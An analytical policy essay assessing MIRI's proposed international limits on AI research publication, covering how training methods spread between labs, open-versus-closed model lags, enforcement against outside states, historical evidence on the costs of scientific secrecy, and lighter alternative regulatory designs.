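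A laboratory can rediscover a method without any contact with the one that found it first, though it often gets a hint. When a company releases a product that does something new, its rivals learn that it can be done and roughly where to look.

| Route | Would a publication limit close it? | What else the November agreement would do |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Yes, in member states | Ban teaching and funding of Banned Research |
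| Released code and weights | Code, yes; weights, only if the rule covers them | Cap further training of old models |
| People changing jobs | No | Monitor jobs, interview researchers, ban assistance |
| Independent rediscovery | No | Ban the research itself |

### What frontier developers still publish

Companies already hold back some methods for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had made it harder for them to publish research (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The new rules included a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (Fortune, 2026).

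Besides methods, DeepMind also withheld work that showed Google's models performing worse and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to researchers cited in Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A company's review protects the company's interests, so it may block a useful warning and approve a powerful method that rivals already know. MIRI would want the warning published and the method withheld.

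OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training computation, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Outsiders still know little about how the leading closed models are made. Epoch AI's table of models gives no training computation for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and labels its figure for OpenAI's GPT-5 speculative.

Industry as a whole still publishes AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the industry-funded share of AI papers grew from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020 and has since fallen by 14%, or between one and two percentage points. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found a similar decline in the share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences. The same paper suggests that companies may now release code and data mainly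 when these no longer give them an advantage. If so, companies are keeping back more than a count of their papers would show.

Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, publish much more. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model described the network design, the low-precision number format used in training and the total chip time. It gave the amount of training text but didn't list the sources, and such gaps have become more common. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

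People disagree about how much the undisclosed data mixes matter. The forum post *How useful is the information you get* argues that they are unimportant and that AI companies have few important secrets, since open-weight models come close to theirs with less computation and worse data. But if Patel and Han are right that better data brought most of the recent gains in pretraining, open developers are already withholding some of their most valuable knowledge, and a publication limit would slow the spread of methods less than the number of technical reports suggests.

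### One method, from paper to rivals

DeepSeek published a training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in February 2024, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. The usual approach trained a second model alongside the first to estimate how well an answer should score. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with one another:

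A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Here r_i is the score of answer i, mean(r) is the group's average score, and sd(r) is the standard deviation of the scores, which measures how much they vary. Suppose the model tries a maths problem four times and gets it right twice. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each right answer then gets +1 and each wrong one −1, and training makes the right ones more likely. Omitting the second model saves memory and computation.

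Other laboratories soon used the method:

- **February 2024:** DeepSeek publishes GRPO.
- **September 2024:** Alibaba reports using it for its Qwen2.5-Math models.
- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases R1, a reasoning model trained with it, along with the weights and a paper.
- **May 2025:** Alibaba, for Qwen3, and Nvidia, for its Llama-Nemotron models, report using it.

A publication limit in early 2024 would probably have kept GRPO from Alibaba for a while, but DeepSeek, which invented the method, could still have used it to train R1. Other researchers were close to the same idea. In the month DeepSeek published GRPO, the Canadian company Cohere published a method that also compares a model's answers with one another and needs no second model to estimate scores.

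R1 also shows how little secrecy can delay capable rivals. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, it didn't explain how it had trained the model and hid the model's full reasoning from users, but the release showed everyone that the approach worked. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a coding benchmark, describes R1, released four months later, as the first really capable open reasoning model. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced its own reasoning model in the same week as R1.

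DeepSeek's paper then made the approach easier to copy. It described the training step by step and listed some techniques that had failed, which saved others from trying them. Secrecy about R1 would have hindered smaller groups most, because they could not afford to repeat DeepSeek's experiments.

### Why the four-month lag does not measure publication

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It compared them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For example, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, below the 153.5 scored by Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025.

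The lag of open models behind closed ones varies with the period and the skill. Epoch AI earlier estimated it at three months. Its overview *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities and about seven for reasoning about furniture assembly. On the coding benchmark in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4.

These figures measure the lag between finished models, so they don't show how long a method stays secret. Developers of open models usually have fewer chips, so they would trail even if they knew every method. For example, Epoch's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16 times its estimate for DeepSeek-V3.2.

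Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, can shorten the lag without anyone publishing a method. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* reports fears that rivals are catching up this way. It also claims that competitors can match the best systems within weeks, citing GLM-5, which the Chinese company Z.ai released within a week of Claude Opus 4.6. There is no suggestion that Z.ai copied Opus, and Epoch's scores suggest the two models are less closely matched than the article claims. GLM-5 scored 146.6 and Opus 4.6 scored 155.3, a gap slightly larger than the average.

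Release dates can also understate how far closed models lead open ones. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 researchers gave a clear view on whether companies would release models able to do AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and 20% expected a public release. If companies do keep them internal, outsiders will compare open models with closed models that are no longer the companies' best.

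The largest problem is that closed developers read papers too. If published methods help leaders and followers equally, publication could account for much of everyone's progress yet have no effect on the lag between them. To measure publication's contribution, researchers would have to compare the present world with one in which nobody published, and no such comparison exists.

### What a delay would gain

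Suppose a publication limit delayed each method by four months, the time between o1-preview and R1. At MIRI's rate of threefold improvement a year, developers who were four months behind would need about 1.4 times as much computation (3^(4/12)) for the same result. After this one-time delay, their methods would keep improving at the old rate, and the day when a single chip could do the work of 16 chips would come four months later.

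The gain would be larger if discoveries build on one another. If each advance takes a year and researchers must wait another four months to learn about it, every step takes 16 months. Progress then slows from threefold to about 2.3-fold a year, and the time before one H100 can do the work of 16 grows from 2.5 years to nearly 3.4. The true effect probably lies between these cases, because researchers build on their own unpublished work as well as on what others publish.

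A permanent ban on publication could delay the spread of some methods for much longer than four months, especially among people who have few chips and no contacts at a leading company. MIRI worries that such people could do dangerous training on a few unmonitored chips. Publication limits alone would probably delay other frontier laboratories by months, because they have the staff to rediscover most ideas. Slowing those laboratories for years would require the ban on research.

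Researchers who change jobs could also spread methods despite that ban. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind over 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to data in Fortune from Zeki, a firm that tracks AI talent. Zeki's researchers think DeepMind's stricter publication rules may have made it less attractive to scientists, so secrecy might increase the spread of methods through departures.

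DeepMind also uses noncompete clauses, which keep some former employees out of the industry for up to a year. A year is longer than most of the estimated lags, so some of these employees' knowledge may be out of date before they can use it elsewhere. Critics cited in TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025) warn that such clauses may push researchers abroad. Opponents of MIRI's agreement can raise the same objection to a research ban.

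### States outside the agreement

A halt by one country would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

In November 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team addressed this problem in *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?* The team concedes that even a few researchers who moved to a non-party state could help its AI programme out of proportion to their number, and that member states might secretly move forbidden projects there. A non-party state that kept improving its algorithms could also eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, though the team thinks this would take a state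 with little computing power many years.

That estimate depends on how fast an isolated country could progress. Suppose it had a thousandth of the computation that a dangerous model required. Better methods would close the gap in about six years at MIRI's rate of threefold a year, 15 years at Patel and Han's rate, and three years at Ho's best guess of tenfold a year. A single country working alone with few chips would probably progress more slowly. "Many years" is therefore plausible, but the country could use existing AI models to speed up its research.

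MIRI would slow such a country by denying it three things:

- **Chips.** The ban on sales would leave it with its existing chips, which would gradually wear out.
- **Research.** The ban on sharing Banned Research would apply to members' people and companies anywhere in the world.
- **Talent.** Researchers who moved abroad to do forbidden work would risk arrest. Others would get paid positions in safer research, which would make them more expensive to recruit.

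States that joined would get access to the coalition's computing clusters, and poorer ones would get technical support and help with monitoring costs. Members could ban imports of AI services from states that stayed out.

Chips are the easiest of the three to deny, but buyers can get around a sales ban. On 16 November 2026 the United States tightened its export rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. Under MIRI's agreement, outsiders could still rent chips in member states, but inspectors would monitor their use. Scher and colleagues suggest banning such rentals if monitoring proves insufficient.

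A publication limit would bind only authors in member states. A university elsewhere could put a more efficient training method online, and people with 16 unmonitored chips in California or Shanghai could then use it, illegally but with little chance of discovery. Because one active laboratory outside the coalition could undo much of what secrecy inside it had achieved, a publication limit needs broader membership than a chip limit, which a few supplier countries could enforce.

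The objection that a ban would drive research abroad is strongest for ideas that take little computation to find. A few mathematicians could develop such an idea almost anywhere, while training a frontier model abroad would still take thousands of chips.

Research groups inside member states could also continue in secret. These groups would lose the criticism and outside help that publication brings, but they could still read everything published before the ban and anything published abroad.

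### Sanctions and force

Article XII of the November agreement sets out what states could do about an attempt to build ASI. Outside emergencies, they would first use trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy hardware by military force. The article calls such measures a last resort and forbids using them to annex territory or change a government. A state that acted would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop.

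The article would apply to states inside and outside the agreement. A single member could act on credible evidence without asking the Executive Council, which would review the action afterwards. The United States or China could veto a finding against itself. Other members would promise not to treat a justified action as aggression, but countries outside the agreement would not have made that promise.

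Scher and colleagues base the case for using force on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers would deny that training an AI model counts as an armed attack. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. These cases show that states do attack weapons programmes they fear. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the coalition should make its readiness to use force very clear, so that no government miscalculates and force never becomes necessary.

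None of these measures is suited to enforcing a publication limit. Air strikes, which can destroy a data centre, cannot retrieve a published paper. Article XII covers only activities "aimed at developing or deploying ASI", and a researcher who publishes a method for cheaper training might have no such aim. Against a country that merely let its scientists publish, the coalition could in practice use only economic and diplomatic pressure.

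### Where governments and companies stand in late 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but not about limiting research. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that after a summit in Washington in September, they agreed to hold regular talks and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. It says the next round of talks is due in November. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the two governments to work out how to notify each other of incidents, for instance when an AI agent breaks into computers in the other country. They do not expect negotiations on comprehensive AI governance.

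Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving "superintelligence". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) notes that Trump and his officials use this word for AI in general, so the agreement doesn't concern ASI in MIRI's sense.

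Trump and Xi also disagree about international rules, and MIRI's agreement would need the consent of both. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

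Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", and its reported terms cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei went further in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needs to slow down, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

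None of these reported commitments or proposals would limit publishing research. Companies that coordinated their pace might agree to withhold certain methods, but Amodei's three steps do not include such an agreement. The incident channel resembles the secure contacts between officials that MIRI proposes for an early stage of its plan, when researchers could still publish freely.

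## What the limits would cost open science

No state has adopted MIRI's research limits, and any state considering them would have to weigh the losses to science and industry. Scher and colleagues concede that the downsides include forgone benefits, losses for industry, leaks through inspections and some risk of authoritarianism, but they think a race to ASI is more dangerous.

People would lose the benefits of the general-purpose models that nobody would build. AI companies could still sell access to their existing models but could not replace them with much better ones, so they would have to compete on price and applications. Chip designers would lose more, since they earn much of their money by selling a better chip every year or two, and work on any better AI chip would be Restricted Research.

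Leaks would be harder to prevent than in nuclear inspections, even if auditors under MIRI's agreement faced criminal penalties for revealing what they learn, as staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency do. An auditor who understands a training method can use it anywhere with enough chips, whereas a nuclear inspector cannot build a plant just by memorising its layout. The auditors would also come from the two countries that compete most in AI.

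Researchers would also work under conditions that most academics have never experienced. The candidate measures in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* include monitoring software on work devices, secure rooms where personal phones are forbidden, and police stings that offer researchers fake jobs on secret projects. Scher warns that some of his 28 measures may prove undesirable on closer study. He lists political repression, surveillance overreach and the suppression of legitimate research as risks if governments adopt the measures without safeguards. He adds that even well-meaning officials could damage permitted research by applying the rules badly.

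### Damage outside AI

Scher and colleagues are "hopeful" that the research restriction can be narrow and have "negligible collateral damage outside of AI". Their hope is about how officials would apply the rules, and they offer no estimate to support it.

It is reasonable to hope that the limits would spare scientists who use AI as a finished tool. A chemist could go on using the models she has. The hope is less reasonable for sciences that borrow new methods from AI research. Google researchers designed the transformer for translating languages. A few years later DeepMind built attention, the transformer's central operation, into AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and has become a standard tool in biology. If a ban had stopped work on better language models in 2016, biologists might have waited much longer for such a tool, and nobody would have known that the ban had delayed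 it.

MIRI could answer that a biologist would remain free to invent a network design for proteins. That would preserve some of the benefit, but the limits might still apply to her design if it also worked well on text.

### How many papers the limits would reach

Nobody has classified the AI literature by whether Article VIII would restrict it. The wording of the article suggests a rough division:

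| Position | Research |
|---|---|
| Inside | New training methods and network designs for general-purpose models, distributed training, design and manufacture of AI chips |
| Near | Reinforcement learning, optimisation theory, data selection, interpretability, alignment methods, learning from small data sets |
| Outside | Use of existing methods in medicine, climate science or materials, studies of bias, tests of existing models, prompting, social science about AI |

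Stanford's 2025 *AI Index* counted more than 242,000 AI papers in computer science for 2023. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, received about 21,600 submissions in 2025 and accepted about 5,300.

If officials read "significantly" and "dramatically" strictly, Restricted Research might be only 1% of AI papers, or about 2,400 a year, including some 200 NeurIPS submissions. If they restricted most work on better training methods, the share might be 25%, or about 60,000 papers, including 5,400 NeurIPS submissions. Both percentages are guesses, chosen to show how much depends on the interpretation. The limits would also affect researchers whose work is near the boundary, who would have to ask for rulings or avoid the subject.

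A count of papers would also understate the loss if officials restricted the most important ones, as they would try to do. The American government did this with patents during the Second World War.

### Wartime secrecy orders

In July 1940, Congress let the Patent Office order inventors to keep their applications secret. By the end of the war, the office had issued more than 11,000 orders, covering about one in 25 applications. The orders were concentrated in a few fields. Between 1942 and 1944, officials kept secret nearly one in three or four applications in computing and communications, a category that included radar. In November 1945, the government cancelled almost all the orders at once.

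In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used this sudden end to measure the harm the secrecy had done. He used archives to identify about three quarters of the orders and linked them to patents. The secret patents later received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents from the same field and year, which suggests that officials did pick out important inventions.

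Gross compared companies' patenting before and after the war according to the share of their wartime applications that the government had kept secret. Companies with a high share were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the difference lasted until at least 1960. Small companies and companies without government research contracts accounted for most of the difference. Some companies may have continued inventing without applying for patents. Gross thinks many changed or stopped their research, because the effect was stronger among small companies, which would have found it harder than large ones to rely on trade secrets.

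Gross also looked at whether secrecy held back later inventors. Since nearly all the orders ended together, an application from 1940 usually stayed secret for years and one from 1945 for only months. He compared each group with unrestricted patents from the same field and year. Among companies without government contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. The gap came mainly from inventions that followed the original by three or four years, and then it faded. Long secrecy seems to have prevented a generation of follow-on inventions, but other inventors did not permanently overlook the work.

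Product catalogues from the chemical company Du Pont give some evidence of the commercial cost of secrecy. Gross searched them for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from patents officials had never reviewed appeared there, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions.

The orders also kept the inventions secret, as the government wanted. New technical words from the secret patents did not become noticeably more common in other patents and in books until 1945, when the government lifted the orders. This is some of the best evidence that a government can keep a broad range of privately developed technology out of public view for several years.

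The evidence applies only partly to AI. Wartime inventors brought their work to the government because they wanted patents, while an AI researcher can upload a paper without asking anyone. They were also at war, and the orders had an obvious end. But the orders stopped inventors from selling their inventions as well as describing them, so they resemble MIRI's ban on research more closely than a limit on publication alone would.

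Gross found no measurable loss of follow-on inventions from companies with contracts from the government's wartime research office. These companies could ask permission to share secret work, especially with military suppliers. If sharing explains the difference, MIRI could preserve much of the scientific value of Controlled Research by letting approved researchers exchange it.

Past secrecy orders suggest that limits on publication could be hard to lift. A recommendation from any one of four agencies could impose secrecy, but all four had to agree to end it early, which could take two to six months. An official wrote in 1945 that the "natural tendency" was to play it safe and leave an order in place. Under the November agreement, relaxing a restriction would need the consent of both the United States and China. An official would also be blamed far more for releasing a dangerous method than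 for holding back a harmless one.

### Opening access to research mice

Biologists have seen the reverse case, in which research became more open. In the 1990s, DuPont controlled patents on Cre-lox and Onco, two techniques for engineering mice. Scientists who wanted to use these mice needed costly licences and had to report to the company every year. In 1998 and 1999, the National Institutes of Health negotiated agreements that reduced these requirements to a one-page form and a small fee. Mice made with other techniques became no easier to get, so they could serve as a comparison.

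*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) tracked citations to the papers that first described more than 2,000 engineered mice. Agreements made about a tenth of these mice easier for researchers to access. The study compared how citations changed for these mice and for the rest, using difference-in-differences, which removes trends that affected both groups equally. Citations to the newly accessible mice rose significantly, and most of the increase came from researchers or institutions that had not used those mice before. The new papers also appeared in a wider range of journals and used subject keywords that nobody had previously linked to those mice.

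*Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016), the American Economic Association's summary of the published version of the study, reports that the agreements did not appear to reduce the creation of new Cre-lox or Onco mice, although the usual defence of patents is that scientists will invent less if others can use their work freely. The summary puts the sample at 2,171 mice.

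For AI, the finding about newcomers matters most. Before the agreements, established laboratories could already work with the mice, and the restrictions mainly kept out newcomers who wanted to try something unusual. A publication limit would probably affect AI similarly, because a frontier company can rediscover many methods itself, while a small university group depends on reading about them.

MIRI could accept all of this and still disagree about what it means for AI. More newcomers and more unexpected directions are plainly good in mouse genetics, but in AI they make it more likely that someone finds a new paradigm that needs little computation, which is one of the three risks MIRI wants to reduce. Part of what Murray and colleagues count as a loss is therefore what MIRI wants restriction to achieve. The real loss is the harmless research that would disappear along with the dangerous research,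 and neither citation study can separate the two.

Mice also have to be bred and shipped, whereas a new method costs nothing to copy. Restrictions on a method might therefore exclude fewer people than DuPont's licences did, or exclude them only until the method leaked.

### Suspicion of scientists with ties to China

From 2018, American agencies investigated scientists who might have hidden Chinese funding or appointments. *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared American life scientists who had collaborated with colleagues in China with those who had collaborated with colleagues in other countries. After the investigations began, the first group's output fell relative to the second's, especially when the comparison accounted for the quality of papers. Most of these scientists were never investigated themselves.

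*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) reports a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, 61% of whom said they had thought about leaving the country. This evidence is limited because the survey had no comparison group and worried scientists may have been more likely to respond.

The investigations concerned undeclared ties and did not ban any subject, yet they seem to have discouraged lawful research. MIRI's agreement would give researchers more to fear, including interviews with foreign officials and possible prison terms. Chinese-born researchers do much of the AI research in the United States, so the burden would probably fall disproportionately on them. The agreement would make the U.S. and Chinese governments partners, which might ease suspicion of ordinary collaboration. But each would suspect the other of running a secret project, and a researcher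 with friends in both countries would be an obvious person to question.

### Particular losses and the replies to them

Other scientists could not replicate a banned result, yet the restrictions themselves depend on replication. Estimates of yearly algorithmic progress already differ widely, and studies like Gundlach and colleagues' help to explain why. During a halt, officials would need such studies to decide whether the FLOP limits were still safe. They could run them in monitored facilities, with American and Chinese scientists checking each other's work. But if those scientists wrongly concluded that an approach was dangerous, outsiders could not show that the ban on it rested on a mistake. MIRI can reply that an error in a banned method would do no harm because nobody may use the method, but this does not address errors in deciding what to ban.

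Published methods also help outsiders scrutinise companies. A researcher who knows how a company trained a model can suggest where to look for faults. The largest companies already publish little of this, and auditors inside them would see more than the public does now. But the auditors would report to governments, and could keep an embarrassing finding from the public as easily as a company can. A halt would have one real advantage for independent researchers, who often finish studying a model only after its developer has replaced it. If developers replaced models more slowly, these researchers could study the same ones for years.

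Losing safety research is a more serious problem for MIRI's own plan. People who favour continued development at a controlled pace argue that a research ban would slow alignment along with capabilities. They say more capable models would be useful both as research assistants and as subjects for experiments, so governments should allow as much progress as developers can keep under control.

Scher and colleagues answer this in their discussion of automating alignment research. They argue that the first human-level systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and that making them more capable would increase the danger. The systems would also have to be trustworthy, or at least controllable enough to do useful work, and they think neither is likely. This is a reasonable argument against depending on automated research, but it does not show that human alignment researchers would work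 better without open publication of new training methods. A halt would give them more years, but in each year they would have fewer colleagues, fewer new ideas and older models to test. Whether they made more progress overall would depend on whether alignment mainly needs time or experiments with capable systems, and experts disagree about which.

The limits would affect students early in their careers. Doctoral students normally earn a reputation by publishing, and one who worked close to banned research could spend years on a thesis that officials then classified as Banned. MIRI could point out that students may still learn from existing textbooks and move into applications or safety. Many would, especially if governments funded their positions. But when the halt ended, the world would need people able to build ASI carefully. Gross found that companies still avoided affected fields 15 years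 after a five-year restriction, which suggests that expertise might not return quickly after the decades-long halt MIRI has proposed.

Researchers in poorer countries depend more than others on methods that save computation, because they cannot make up for a worse method with more chips. At Patel and Han's rate of 1.57-fold a year, ten more years of open publication would let a university train the same model with about a ninetieth of the computation. A ban would not remove all of that gain, because Article VIII covers only large improvements. The agreement would offer poorer members access to shared computing clusters, and extinction would harm them as much as anyone. Still, their scientists, who can now download a method without permission, would depend on access that other governments control.

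### Who would hold power

The November agreement would let a small number of officials inspect large computers, monitor where scientists work and decide what they may study. An authoritarian government could use these powers against people who have nothing to do with ASI. For example, it could accuse a dissident programmer of Restricted Research and claim that the evidence was too dangerous to make public.

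Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but argue that an unrestricted race would concentrate power much more. A private company, perhaps with a government partner, would probably build the first ASI. If the company managed to align it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, and the public would have little say. A halt would give governments time to set up institutions that could prevent this.

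Some company leaders share part of this worry. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, quote an unnamed chief executive of an AI company who admits that AI companies themselves could use the technology to seize power.

MIRI's reply is strong against anyone who expects companies to build a controllable ASI soon, but it fits less well with MIRI's main argument that nobody can align an ASI with current methods. If that is true, the makers of an ASI would lose control of it too and gain no lasting power. The main argument therefore addresses the possibility that ASI kills everyone, while the reply addresses the possibility that it obeys a few people. Someone who doubts both, and expects AI to remain a useful but limited technology for decades, would see only the power that the agreement itself creates.

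The comparison also leaves out options between an unrestricted race and a research ban, such as a halt that controls chips and training runs but leaves research free. That halt would already prevent a company from openly building an ASI with today's methods. To justify the added risk of abuse from restricting research as well, MIRI must rely on its claim that better methods would eventually make the other limits ineffective.

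Scher and colleagues suggest that sharing control between several countries, keeping legal powers narrow and being transparent could reduce the danger. They note that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts nuclear publications. These precedents show that a democracy can survive such powers, though each covers a smaller part of science than a broad ban on better AI methods might.

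American patent law offers two further safeguards, a right of appeal and yearly renewal. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 introduced both for secrecy orders, which during the war had no expiry date and allowed no appeal. According to Gross, officials issued only 1,171 orders on 5.8 million applications between 2005 and 2015, or about one in 5,000. Drafters could copy both safeguards into Article VIII. Neither would stop a determined dictatorship from abusing the agreement, but they would make it harder for officials elsewhere to keep restrictions out of habit.

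### Cheaper designs

Governments could try to limit dangerous research in ways that do less damage to science. The comparison below lists which of MIRI's three risks would remain under each design, assuming that limits on chips and training runs stay in place. The entries are judgements, since nobody has tested any of these designs on AI.

| Design | What science would keep | Steady progress | Sudden jumps | New paradigms |
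|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary norms | Almost everything | Remains | Slightly reduced | Remains |
| Delayed publication | Credit and eventual replication | Postponed | Postponed, which gives time to respond | Postponed if inventors obey |
| Review before publication | Most papers | Mostly remains | Reduced if reviewers recognise them | Mostly remains |
| Limits on public funding | Private research and free publication | Mostly remains | Slightly reduced | Reduced in universities |
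| Ban on ASI alone | Almost everything | Remains | Remains | Remains |

Voluntary norms would ask researchers to hold back the riskiest methods. They would impose little burden and need no inspectors. Scher expects in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that if capable groups neither published nor leaked their methods, outsiders would learn only what the open-source community knew, perhaps several months behind the frontier. He adds that this would delay forbidden projects at first but give no ongoing assurance that they had not advanced. One company could also undo the others' restraint by publishing, as Joliot's team did in 1939.

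A fixed delay would be easier to enforce fairly, because officials would not have to decide how dangerous each paper was. Authors could register their results at once, as Breit's committee allowed physicists to do, and publish a year or two later. Gross's results suggest that science recovers from such a delay, though it loses some follow-on work. The main benefit would be that if someone invented another method as important as the transformer, governments would have a year to lower the FLOP limits before everyone could use it. But steady progress would resume once the first delayed papers appeared, and the inventors could use their own methods during the delay.

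Review before publication would let most papers through and hold back a few. It would work best against a large, obvious improvement. Reviewers would find it hard to stop steady progress made through many papers that each look modest, and they might not recognise a new paradigm at all. Review would also stop only publication, so a company could still use a rejected method privately. If reviewers could refuse a paper permanently, this design would raise the same constitutional problems as MIRI's, but for fewer authors.

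Limits on public funding would be the easiest design to adopt in the United States. University researchers are more likely to explore alternatives to deep learning, so these limits might slow new paradigms more than they slowed companies' steady progress. Academics would bear most of the burden, and companies would hold a larger share of the field's knowledge.

Leahy and Alfour propose to ban ASI itself and to have an international agreement regulate and monitor its precursors. "Precursors" is their term for the tools, techniques, equipment and other resources that matter for building ASI, many of which also have ordinary scientific, commercial or military uses. The agreement's rules would take effect only after enough countries had joined, so that no country had to go first.

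If such an agreement left research legal, it would avoid nearly all the harm to science described above. A law against building ASI would still deter companies that openly aim for it, and investors might withdraw. But all three of MIRI's risks would remain, because researchers could lawfully keep reducing the computation needed to build ASI. Leahy and Alfour recognise this problem when they argue against a ban on new American data centres. They cite Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, who estimates that training GPT-2 may have originally cost about $43,000 and that training an equivalent model now costs about $73. Some of that saving comes from better chips, but much comes from better methods.

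But their own design may also restrict some research. They count techniques among the precursors and criticise AI companies for publishing key techniques that rivals can use. They do not say which techniques an agreement would regulate or how. If the agreement restricted the publication of important training methods, it would harm open science in much the same way as MIRI's proposal.

A time limit could reduce the harm to open science from any of these designs. Scher and colleagues concede that a pause of about five years might substantially reduce the risk compared with the present race, though they think it might not be enough. Governments could ban the research for five years and require a new decision to extend the ban. By then they would have evidence that nobody has now about how fast methods improve when chips are scarce.

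MIRI's best argument against starting with light restrictions is that tightening them later may not work. Barnett warns that continued algorithmic progress could leave governments unable to restrain AI. If a government waited for proof of danger, the dangerous algorithm might already be on thousands of computers.

In August 2026, the think tank IFP concluded that some steps toward giving governments the option to slow automated AI research are justified, although it is unclear how much automation will speed up AI or how dangerous that would be. One of its reasons is that, without preparation, a public backlash against AI could push politicians into badly reasoned measures, including broad bans.
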